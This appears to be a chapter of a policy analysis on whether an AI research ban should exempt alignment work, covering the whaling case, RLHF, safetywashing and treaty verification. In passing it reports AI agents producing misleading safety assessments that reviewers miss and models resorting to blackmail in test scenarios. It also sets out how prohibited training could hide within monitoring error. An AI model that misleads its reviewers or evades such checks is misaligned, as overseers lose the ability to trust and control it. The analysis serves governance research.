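Evidence of a prohibited purpose is also harder to find when the researchers have no hostile intent. An investigator who suspects a chemical company can look for false customers or a plan of attack, but one at an AI company might find only enthusiastic messages about curing cancer. After a ban, the company's staff would have a reason to describe their work as alignment research, and some would sincerely believe that it was.

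Whaling is a closer precedent than poison gas, because commercial whalers aren't hostile to anybody either. Members of the 1946 whaling convention agreed in 1982 to stop commercial whaling, but the convention lets governments issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan began a research programme soon after it accepted the moratorium. Under a second programme, which began in 2005, Japan planned to kill about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year. Australia challenged that programme in court in 2010.

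In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice ruled against Japan by twelve votes to four, according to the court's summary of the judgment. The judges asked whether the design and implementation of Japan's whaling programme were reasonable in relation to its stated aims, without deciding what counts as good science or looking for the private motives of Japanese officials.

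The new programme had much the same aims as the old one but roughly doubled the target for minke whales. Japan caught far fewer than planned, only 103 in the 2012–13 season, and said it could still get meaningful results. The judges took this as a sign that the targets were larger than the science required. They also found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales and use other methods more. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, and neither related to the programme's aims.

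A reviewer could similarly ask the laboratory that wants a stronger model why it needs 5 × 10²⁶ operations rather than 10²⁵, whether it has tried smaller models, and what it has published from earlier ones. The answers would be useful even if everyone involved was sincere.

*Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* calls it seriously flawed to accept that the programme was scientific research but deny that the permits were for purposes of research. The majority's distinction seems sound, because a government can do real research on a scale that only some other aim explains. Yusuf also argued that reviewing a research plan was the job of the whaling commission's Scientific Committee, not the court's. That objection would be even stronger for AI, since few judges could tell whether an experiment needs a larger model.

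The whaling case took almost four years. Japan then started a smaller research programme, and in 2019 it left the convention and resumed commercial whaling. If a case about an AI model took four years, the company could train several generations of models before the court ruled.

### Research with two purposes

The clause needs a rule for projects like the obedience experiment, which have both a permitted and a prohibited purpose. Drafters could require the permitted purpose to be the only one, the main one or just one of several.

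A sole-purpose rule would allow research only if all its purposes were permitted. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is similar in that it prohibits lasers specifically designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", so a lawful second function doesn't exempt them. A sole-purpose rule is hard to evade by adding a respectable aim, but it would forbid the obedience experiment, because the product division wants a better product to sell. It might also forbid most alignment research at AI companies. Universities and governments could continue that research, but they usually have fewer chips and less access to the strongest models.

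A main-purpose rule would classify research by its most important aim. The *CWC* uses one when it requires states to declare laboratories and test sites that they designed or used "primarily for development of chemical weapons". Such a rule is workable for a building because an inspector can find out what most of the staff did there. It is much harder to apply to a single training run that two departments want for different reasons. The company would presumably learn to have its safety team write the proposal, so that safety appeared to be the main purpose.

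Under an any-purpose rule, a project would need only one permitted purpose to pass the intent half of the clause. All four projects would pass, but so would an ordinary commercial training run with a small study of deception attached. Only the limits on methods, scale and results would restrain anybody.

The rule the International Court of Justice used in the whaling case seems better than all of these. The court accepted that governments often have several aims, and that selling whale meat to pay for research did not by itself make a permit unlawful. But the research aims alone had to justify the programme as Japan designed and carried it out.

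For the obedience experiment, a reviewer would ask what the safety team would have done if nobody had planned to sell the model. The team would probably still have retrained a model of about the same size, so the experiment could go ahead. But it might not have needed to release the model, so the company could have trouble justifying a sale. Customers would then go on using the less obedient version, which is an awkward result. Drafters could avoid this by explicitly permitting the release of safer models, but they would have to decide how much extra capability to accept in return.

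### Whose intention counts when AI chooses the experiments

The project with 200 agents could involve three parties, none of whom chose the 4,000 experiments. One person writes the instruction, a company operates the agents, and another company may have developed the model they run on. The instructor wants a model that admits mistakes. The operator may also hope for cheaper training. The developer, which may never have heard of the project, built a model that is good at research in general.

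Looking for the agents' own intention would create a legal problem. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, points out that the law imposes duties on persons, which AI agents are not. Telling them to follow the law is, at present, like saying "cows should follow the law". The institute wants developers to design agents that refuse to act illegally for the people they serve. Such an agent might stop work when it noticed it had found a cheaper way to train models, but it would have to apply the same unclear rule about mixed purposes that people find difficult.

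The law could instead hold people responsible for results they should have expected. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that developers should not escape responsibility for an injury merely because an autonomous agent caused it in a novel or obscure way. By the same reasoning, an operator who lets agents search freely through training methods could not claim to be surprised when they find a more efficient one. The article is about personal injury, so lawmakers would have to adapt its argument to a research ban. The ban would also then test for likely effects instead of purpose.

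The research can go wrong even if everyone involved has a permitted purpose. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments without trying to sabotage anything. When developers reward agents for work that passes review, the mistakes that remain tend to be those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The company might then sincerely report that its agents had found an alignment method when they had mainly found a way to make a model look honest.

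The chemical convention probably offers the most workable answer. On a sensible reading, the intention that matters is that of whoever has the chemical at the time. For automated research, the instructor's intention would count when the project starts, and the operator's would count once results arrive. If the operator learned on the tenth day that its agents had found a cheaper way to train models and told them to pursue it, the project would have a prohibited purpose from then on, whatever the original instruction. A developer would be responsible if it supplied the agents for that purpose.

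Reviewers could also look at how the operator scores the agents' work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Benchmarks chosen in advance determined whether a fix worked. Such a score records in writing what the operator wants, and agents will probably follow it more closely than a general statement of purpose.

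The score can also have two purposes. Researchers need to check that a fix hasn't made a model worse at other tasks, so they measure its general ability. If the agents earn credit for raising that number, rather than just keeping it steady, the operator has told them to do capabilities research. A reviewer could require the operator to give no credit for raising it above the starting level. The agents might still find improvements by accident, but they would have less reason to look for them.

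### The case for the clause

The strongest reason to use a purpose clause is that it covers methods nobody has invented yet. In 1899 European governments banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) recounts that Germany argued after Ypres that it had not broken this ban because its soldiers had released the chlorine from canisters by hand. A ban on gas intended to kill soldiers would have ruled out that argument. Similarly, a company could avoid a list of forbidden training methods by inventing a new method, but under the model clause it would still need a permitted purpose.

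Lists can also become too broad as technology changes. An 1868 declaration banned explosive or inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grams because of the wounds they caused. Armies now routinely use tracer bullets and small grenades that fall under the ban's wording. Scharre and Lamberth note that states have nevertheless kept to its purpose, since they don't commonly use bullets meant to explode inside a person.

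A purpose clause would spare much harmless work that a strict list might catch. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of them with fewer than about 10²¹ operations. A compute limit low enough to stop that work would also stop the obedience experiment and many student projects. The book treaty's *Article VIII* has the same problem, because it restricts even small improvements in training methods. Under the model clause, a student could study a training method without an official's permission if the purpose and scale were acceptable.

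Finally, the researcher would have to justify the work. Japan lost because the evidence did not establish that its whaling programme was reasonable for its stated aims. Australia did not have to prove that Japan secretly wanted the meat. One of the 28 verification measures Scher lists for AI is the registration and review of research plans before work begins. A laboratory that had filed a plan could not easily invent an alignment purpose after finding a more efficient training method. Honest laboratories would have more paperwork, but also a record to show if somebody accused them.

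### The case for a list or a flat ban

The purpose clause clearly permitted only one of the four cases, and a company's lawyers would argue that it permits the other three as well. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a September 2025 essay on banning artificial general intelligence, compares this to the way multinationals legally avoid most of their taxes. The essay argues that society can tolerate that, but not a ban on dangerous AI that companies are 80% successful in avoiding.

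The essay recommends strict liability, under which a company breaks the law by doing something prohibited, whatever it intended. American export law already applies this standard to anyone who supplies restricted software without a licence. Nuclear controls likewise use measurable amounts, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, so inspectors don't have to guess what a government plans to do with the material.

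Scharre and Lamberth reach a similar conclusion from a broader history of arms control. They find that agreements need clear lines to succeed, and that simple ones such as "no gas" work best because each state knows what to expect of the others. Under a cap of 10²⁴ operations, the proposal to train a stronger model would be 500 times over the limit, and nobody would need to debate whether smaller models could answer the question. Honest researchers could also find out whether an experiment was legal before spending money on it.

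The stakes strengthen this argument. Syria's violations of the chemical convention killed many people, but other governments could still respond, and the treaty survived. If a superintelligence might kill everyone, as the MIRI drafters believe, wrongly permitting one project could do more harm than wrongly refusing hundreds. A treaty could then reasonably forbid anyone from training a stronger model, even for the best alignment research.

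But clear numbers don't stay in the right place. The threefold annual fall in the compute needed for a given capability may be much too low an estimate. In December 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an analysis suggesting that it might be sixtyfold. At that rate, after two years a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would need only:

> 10²⁴ ÷ 60² ≈ 3 × 10²⁰ operations

That is less than the obedience experiment used. The cap would have to be so low that it covered much of the small-scale research its supporters wanted to leave alone. The essay itself dismisses compute caps as blunt and favors limits on abilities such as self-copying without human help, but developers can't reliably predict these abilities before training.

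The case for a flat ban is therefore much stronger for large training runs than for small experiments. Small experiments still carry risk, since many past innovations came from them. But Scher notes that many ideas that work on small models fail on larger ones, and that researchers need more compute to find out which are worth pursuing. A strict limit on large runs would make that testing difficult, so a treaty could reasonably regulate smaller projects by their purpose, at least while the most capable models still take a lot of compute to train.

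## Whether a safety purpose predicts a safety result

Regulating small projects by their purpose makes sense only if research done for safety mostly produces safety. The equivalent assumption holds under the chemical convention, because a factory that uses phosgene to make pesticides ends up with pesticides, and the phosgene becomes a weapon only if somebody diverts it. In AI research, the permitted work can itself produce the capability that a ban's supporters want to prevent.

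### Nothing to divert

If someone diverts phosgene, inspectors may notice the shortfall in the plant's material balance. But a research result is information, so a company can apply it to both a safety project and a commercial one without using it up, and inspectors have no missing stock to look for.

Sometimes safety research makes a model more capable without anyone putting the research to a second use. In the obedience experiment, the retraining that made the model follow instructions also made it better at programming. The company would have ended up with the more capable model even if all its employees had cared only about safety.

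Secrecy can help limit the reuse of safety findings for other purposes. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* suggests that researchers could share some findings only with selected people, and compares this to keeping smallpox samples in very secure laboratories, an analogy it calls imperfect. But secrecy doesn't help when the permitted use itself raises capability, and using an alignment method as intended may produce a stronger model. The analogy fails in this case because storing smallpox as intended doesn't cause an outbreak.

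### Learning from human feedback

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers developed partly as alignment work. OpenAI's alignment team applied it to GPT-3, a language model the company had trained to predict the next word on web pages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three steps. First, 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 31,000 more prompts, using the second model's scores as the reward.

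The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons when both had 175 billion parameters. They also preferred an InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. The computing needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its parameters, so the saving was about:

> 175 billion ÷ 1.3 billion ≈ 135-fold

A saving that large is plainly a capabilities result.

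It was also a real safety result. On tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful ones, though it was no less biased. A defender could add that the small model hadn't learned anything the large one didn't know, and that the training only made existing abilities easier to use. InstructGPT even got worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, which Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training greatly reduced this loss. But customers pay for abilities they can use, and later that year OpenAI used human feedback to train ChatGPT.

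Paul Christiano, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, assessed this line of research in 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He stood by the decision to work on it from 2017 to 2020, but rejected any vague association between progress in RLHF and progress in alignment. On RLHF's contribution to AI capabilities, he argued that imitating good examples worked nearly as well as RLHF, that other people would increasingly have adopted RLHF anyway, and that safety researchers generally contribute little to total progress because they are few and aren't trying to speed it up.

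A critic in the comments thought that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, and credited most of its success to RLHF. The critic also guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion. Christiano replied that $10 billion would then be a 2–5% increase, which might bring human-level AI one or two weeks closer, and put the overall effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. The critic answered that this money would go to more dangerous research than the average AI dollar. Both sides were guessing, and their estimates differ partly because the critic counted the race that ChatGPT set off between Google and Microsoft.

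Christiano's argument applies less well under a ban. If capabilities researchers have stopped work, nobody else is about to find the same method, and the by-products of alignment research might be most of the progress that remains. But if those by-products account for, say, 5% of progress today, a ban that permitted them would still prevent the other 95%. This is a fairly good argument for an alignment exception, as long as the amount of permitted research stays about the same. Companies would undermine the argument if they moved thousands of automated researchers into alignment.

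### What safety benchmarks measure

One famous case can't show how often safety and capability go together. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied this using benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 tests of general ability, then checked how closely the ranking by that score matched the ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to score worse on safety.

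| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions (also used in supervision research) | 77.7% |
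| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids unethical behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, so a company could improve its scores on them by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues call presenting such gains as safety progress "safetywashing." Under a purpose clause, a company could cite the same scores as evidence that its training run was alignment research.

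These correlations are weaker evidence about research itself, because they compare finished models. A high correlation mostly shows that capable models score well on the safety test. It doesn't follow that work on truthfulness will make a model better at mathematics. A low or negative correlation doesn't show that the research is harmless either. Sycophancy tends to get worse as models become more capable, which is a good reason to let people study it under a ban, but a method that reduces it could still have other effects.

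The smaller figures are also uncertain. With 26 models, the typical correlation between two unrelated rankings is:

> 1 ÷ √(26 − 1) = 0.2, or 20%

Chance could therefore easily produce a result between about −40% and 40%, such as those for CrowS-Pairs and Discrim-Eval. It is much less likely to produce the figures at the two ends of the table.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, made similar measurements on tests for AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one test, R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe. A score that gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The share of safe records that models correctly identified correlated with MMLU at only 0.16, down from 0.85 among the first nine models tested. R-Judge's official score was also flawed, because a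 program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models.

More capable models were also somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44. So it still seems broadly true, as in 2024, that some kinds of safety improve with capability and others get worse. But a regulator would be unwise to write any specific correlation into a treaty, especially since both studies used models that are now old.

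### From understanding a model to improving it

People can use the findings of interpretability research to build better models. This research had looked like the easiest to permit, because studying a model's internal activity leaves the model unchanged. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 200 papers and groups their uses under alignment, capability and efficiency. The efficiency papers include methods that find and skip a model's least useful layers, store its less sensitive parts with fewer digits, or retrain only the parts that matter for a task. In one case, researchers improved a model's language understanding by adjusting 0.01% of its parameters.

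Zhang and colleagues looked for practical uses, so their survey can't show what share of interpretability findings have one. They also define the field broadly enough to include the work of an engineer who measures which layers matter in order to delete the others. That engineer might never have heard of alignment, but could truthfully claim the exemption if a treaty exempted "interpretability".

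Interpretability researchers have also used monitoring tools for training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the false claims made by Google's Gemma-3-12B. They trained probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to predict which claims were false and whether an attempted correction had fixed them. They then rewarded the model according to these predictions. With the probes also running during use, the retrained model made 58% fewer false claims and did about as well as before on standard benchmarks. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the retrained model making fewer false claims initially. Most of the rest came from inserting corrections into its answers as it wrote.

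This result mostly supports a purpose clause, since the direct effect was greater accuracy with little change in general ability. The bigger concern is that the technique could be reused. The probes cost about one-ninetieth as much per correction as the method they replaced, in which a larger model searched the web to check each claim. Prasad and colleagues present the technique as a general way to train models on tasks whose results are expensive to check, which is what developers of more capable models need. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) already describes early successes in using models' internal activity to design rewards for training them to reason.

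Researchers disagree about whether to encourage uses of interpretability research beyond safety. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* argues that the field should judge its explanations partly by what people can do with them. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* supports the research but urges people to keep their work closed if it could significantly advance the capabilities frontier. Both assume that good interpretability research will have uses beyond safety.

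### When AI agents do the research

Two recent experiments with AI agents point in different directions. The first is the April 2026 demonstration with nine Claude agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave them the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The agents' score was the share of the possible improvement that they achieved:

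> (strong model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) ÷ (strong model's accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and training on correct labels would bring the strong model to 80%. The score is the share of that gap closed. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and scored 0.23, which would put the strong model's accuracy at 64.6%. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000, which would put it at 79.4%. A higher score on this measure of safety research therefore also means a more accurate model, in this case at judging which of two chat answers is better.

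Where correct labels exist, the agents only recovered ability the model would have had with those labels. But if the method also worked on problems too hard for people to label, developers could use it to train models on those problems, which capabilities researchers also want to do. Ren and colleagues had already concluded that many methods for supervising stronger models were repackaged ways of improving general ability. In practice, the gain didn't carry over to a larger scale. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the model improved by half a point, which was within the noise.

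The second experiment is more favorable to a purpose clause. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents worked on ten alignment failures and produced 1,601 methods for retraining small open models. The researchers used three tests to measure how the best method for each failure affected the models' abilities. Scores on general knowledge stayed level or rose in eight of the ten cases, and scores on school mathematics did so in seven. Scores on following instructions fell in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

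Each of those falls was small enough to be chance, but ten out of ten is suspicious. If a rise and a fall were equally likely and the cases were independent, the probability would be:

> (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or about 0.1%

The ten cases used only five different starting models, so they weren't fully independent. But even if we count only five cases, a fall in all five would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. The agents therefore probably did trade some ability for safety, as one would hope if a safety purpose leads to a safety result.

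But the experiment wasn't designed to detect improvements in a model's abilities, the side effect that matters most to a ban. Its rules rejected methods that clearly damaged those abilities and accepted any that improved them. That is sensible for a company, but a ban would need the opposite rule. The tests were also small, so a fall of less than roughly 11 to 13 points could pass, and a rise of the same size would have been just as hard to distinguish from noise.

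This research also produced the system that the agents worked in. Someone who replaced its deception tests with programming tests would have much of what they needed for automated capabilities research. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 used a similar system to correct an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the corrected model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The best method needed about 2,400 training examples, at least a hundred times fewer than published alignment methods.

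Some projects combine the two purposes. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces a test showing that research agents are poor at locating cheating, and trains agents to work better with people. It describes the result as a path toward "more capable and aligned" research agents. An official applying a purpose clause would have to decide how to treat a paper that states a permitted and a prohibited aim in the same phrase.

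Research done for safety can also fail to improve it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that research agents share weights, training and data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. A hundred experiments that seem to confirm one another might all contain the same error.

### Do some fields add little capability?

Supporters of an alignment exception can reply that the troublesome examples mostly come from training methods, and that a treaty could safely permit evaluation, the detection of deception and work on formal guarantees (mathematical proofs that a system will stay within certain limits). According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, while alignment research has to demonstrate what it cannot be made to do. This is a good reason to expect that such work would be safe to permit, since a proof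 that a model will never copy itself to another computer, for example, wouldn't make the model a better programmer.

For evaluation, the reply is only partly right. Testing a model doesn't improve it, but *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that benchmarking has historically gone together with maximising capability, because developers compete for the highest score. Automated research strengthens this connection. Wen and colleagues now see designing evaluations as the main bottleneck in alignment research, since agents can improve almost anything that somebody can score. A good test helps them make models less deceptive or better at programming, depending on what it measures. A treaty that exempted all "evaluation" would permit both kinds of test.

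The evidence on detecting deception is thinner, though fairly encouraging. Ren and colleagues did not cover transparency or the detection of anomalies and hidden behaviours in models, because those areas had no well-established benchmarks. Prasad and colleagues found little change in general ability when they used probes to reduce false claims. The automated researchers' best method against deception made a model worse at following instructions. Neither project shows what would happen if someone reused its methods for another purpose.

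None of these studies measured the side effects of research on formal guarantees. The argument that such research is harmless seems plausible, but Ren and colleagues found intuitive arguments of this kind unreliable when they checked them against data.

The reply is strongest for research that deliberately removes abilities. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes work with the research company AE Studio on limiting a model's access to dangerous knowledge, such as how to design a deadly pathogen, while keeping it available to trusted users. More capable models generally know more of this material, so the research succeeds if it reverses one effect of making models more capable.

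### Sorting by field

A treaty that sorted research by field would be harder to abuse than one that relied on stated purpose. Ren and colleagues observe that people often treat work as safety research because a safety team did it, even when it is "one reframing and a new author list away" from an ordinary capabilities paper. A field at least describes something about the work. But the fields in common use are too broad, as three pairs of measurements from *Safetywashing* show:

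| Field | Closely tied to capability | Not closely tied |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | BBQ questions with enough context to answer: 76.8% | BBQ questions without enough context: −37.3% |
| Calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) | Brier score: 95.5% | Calibration error: 20.1% |
| Resistance to misleading or hostile inputs | ANLI, a set of tricky reasoning questions: 81.5% | Human-written prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards: −31.4% |

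(The calibration figures compare each measure with accuracy on MMLU instead of the overall capability score.)

The two calibration measures use the same answers from the same models, but the Brier score also rewards accuracy, which is enough to make it a test of capability. An official who knew only that a project was about calibration could not tell which measure its researchers were trying to improve.

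Sorting projects by what they produce would probably work better. A report on how an existing model fails adds relatively little capability and could have general permission, as long as the project doesn't also release a test that developers can train against. A project that produces a changed model or a new training method needs a check for side effects, whatever its field. The probes of Prasad and colleagues would fall under the lenient rule while they only monitored a model, and under the stricter one once they supplied its reward.

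*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reports a safety method with only a marginal effect on general capabilities, notes that developers are more likely to adopt methods that barely reduce a model's capabilities. Today's popular alignment methods may therefore be better for capabilities than alignment research as a whole. A ban could make room for methods that companies now reject because they make a product worse.

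Checking for side effects would take larger tests than researchers normally run. Suppose a model answers about 60% of questions correctly, and a regulator wants to notice a rise of two percentage points. If the old and new models each answer n questions, the rise exceeds the usual margin of error only when:

> 1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ n) < 0.02, or n > about 4,600

The automated researchers' mathematics test had 200 questions. Giving both models the same questions would reduce the number needed, and running a few thousand questions is cheap compared with training a large model. But such a test wouldn't show that a new method had made training cheaper. Somebody would have to train models with the old and new methods and compare the cost, which is itself capabilities research.

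## What inspectors of AI research could and could not see

A regulator has to know that a new method exists before it can test it for side effects. Under a purpose clause, it would also have to find out why somebody developed it. Specialists have proposed many ways to check compliance with an AI agreement, from power meters to interviews. Most measure how much computing a laboratory does, and some also identify the type of work, but few provide evidence of its purpose.

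The two teams described at the start are a useful test case. One retrains a model to deceive its users less, and the other retrains the same model on the same chips to write better software.

### Chips and power

Computing power is the easiest part of AI research to check, because chips are physical objects. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that large clusters are detectable, that governments can restrict access to them and that inspectors can measure their capacity. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy and share.

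Scher and colleagues would start with an inventory. Article V of their November 2025 draft gives each country 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips and place it in a declared facility. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Even broken chips would count until inspectors had certified their destruction.

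Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with about 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect finding one to become quite difficult below 100. New chips are easier to track than old ones because one company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors.

A register shows only how much computing a laboratory could do, so inspectors could attach sensors to learn how much it did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes devices that would record power draw, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Analysts would compare the readings with the work the operator had declared. If the chips used more power than that work needed, or took suspiciously long to finish it, the operator might have used some of the computing for undeclared work.

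This is a material balance for computing, and it has the same trouble with small discrepancies. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, and each performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the rate that the November draft assumes:

> 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × (30 × 86,400) ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations

If the sensors measure the total operations at one site in a month to within 5%, the uncertainty is about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, so a prohibited run could fit within that error. Baker and colleagues think such sensors are best suited to agreements under which a small undeclared fraction of computation would not matter much.

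Power and network readings can also help inspectors distinguish training a model from running a finished one. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model must exchange far more data with one another than chips that run one. Article VII would therefore let inspectors restrict the connections between chips, so that a data centre could serve customers but could hardly train a large model. Late-stage training may be harder to distinguish, because much of it consists of running a model and scoring its answers.

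This is only very coarse evidence of type. Baker and colleagues conclude that such readings can't identify which sort of training is under way. Both teams are training a model on the same chips with about the same electricity, so an inspector with only a chip register and a power meter couldn't tell the two experiments apart.

### Reruns of declared work

Inspectors would learn more from a detailed declaration that they could check. Under Article VII, operators would declare what their chips were doing, and the treaty's technical body could arrange to repeat some of that work. For a training run, the company would hand over its code, its data and copies of the model saved at intervals. Inspectors would pick some of those intervals at random, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next, and see whether they got nearly the same result.

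Checking a small sample can be enough to catch a large falsehood. Suppose a company declares 10,000 segments of work, of which 200 are false, and inspectors rerun 100. If a rerun always exposes a false segment, the chance of finding at least one is:

> 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If only 20 segments are false, the chance falls to about 18%. Real reruns would be less conclusive, and Baker and colleagues list several unsolved technical problems with them.

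Companies would also worry about handing over their models. One solution is a computing cluster that both sides help secure, which can take in a lot of information but releases only a result such as "pass" or "fail". Another is for AI chips to keep signed records of the code and data they process. The UK AI Security Institute has used existing chip features to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues don't expect current chips to resist a determined government. Replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop robust versions.

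A successful rerun establishes quantity and type fairly well, because it confirms that the company trained this model on this data by this method. In the simplest case it also indicates purpose well, since the code specifies what the training rewards. One team's program would reward true statements and the other's would reward working software, so an inspector who could read both could easily tell the teams apart.

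Judging research by its purpose would not work for the company that retrained its model to follow instructions, because a single program served both its safety team and its product division. They wanted the same result for different reasons.

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors can use methods like these to check a rule if drafters can state it in terms of measurable properties of models, data and code. A laboratory's reason for an experiment is not such a property, but drafters can sometimes find a substitute. To limit military AI, for example, Baker and colleagues suggest restricting the use of weapons data in training. A treaty could similarly list the kinds of data and reward that count as alignment work. Inspectors would then check the type of work instead of its purpose, as they would under the November draft's list of approved training methods.

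Optimists about verification mostly have measurable rules in mind. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) found that, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, states could probably verify many agreements without speculative advances. Verifying some agreements would need only existing hardware, while verifying others would require major investment.

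*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* is more pessimistic, arguing that the obstacles to verifying restrictions on advanced AI may have no technical solution. It suggests considering giving one international body a monopoly on the restricted work. Monitoring could then be less invasive, though states would lose some sovereignty. Inspectors would presumably have to establish only that nobody else was doing the work, whatever the reason. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the size of a training run is much easier to check than the purpose of a research programme.

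### Small experiments and weakening limits

Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to "large-scale" computing, which they define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Near the bottom of that range, 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform:

> 2,000 × 10¹⁵ × (60 × 86,400) ≈ 10²⁵ operations

Of the four projects tested against the model clause, only the stronger model built to test for deception is that large. The other three are at least 250 times smaller. To monitor them, inspectors would need more precise methods and access to small clusters, perhaps even to consumer hardware. Baker and colleagues regard the omission partly as an advantage, because it limits government overreach. But it is a problem for a purpose clause, because the proposed methods work best on large training runs, for which a flat limit is the better rule anyway, and mostly miss the small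 experiments that the clause would regulate.

The large runs won't stay large, either. If the computing needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, a fixed limit of 10²⁴ operations would after four years permit a model as capable as one that originally took:

> 10²⁴ × 3⁴ ≈ 8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about twenty times what DeepSeek-R1 used. To hold capability steady, the treaty would have to lower its limit to about 1.2 × 10²² operations, close to the level below which the draft requires no approval.

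The smallest cluster that inspectors have to find would shrink at the same rate. The draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s partly because they would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. After three years of threefold annual gains, the equivalent run would take about 3.7 × 10²² operations, and a single H100 could finish it in about 14 months. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

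Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. That single idea equaled nearly two years of average progress, and a similar jump might give a treaty's officials little time to react.

All these figures assume that research continues at its usual pace, and the draft restricts research largely to prevent that. If the restriction worked, the limit on computing would stay effective much longer. But inspectors would have to verify the restriction, and many experiments that improve training are too small to show up in a count of chips or operations. An exception for alignment research would add to the problem if permitted projects kept finding ways to train with less computing, as the 200 agents did.

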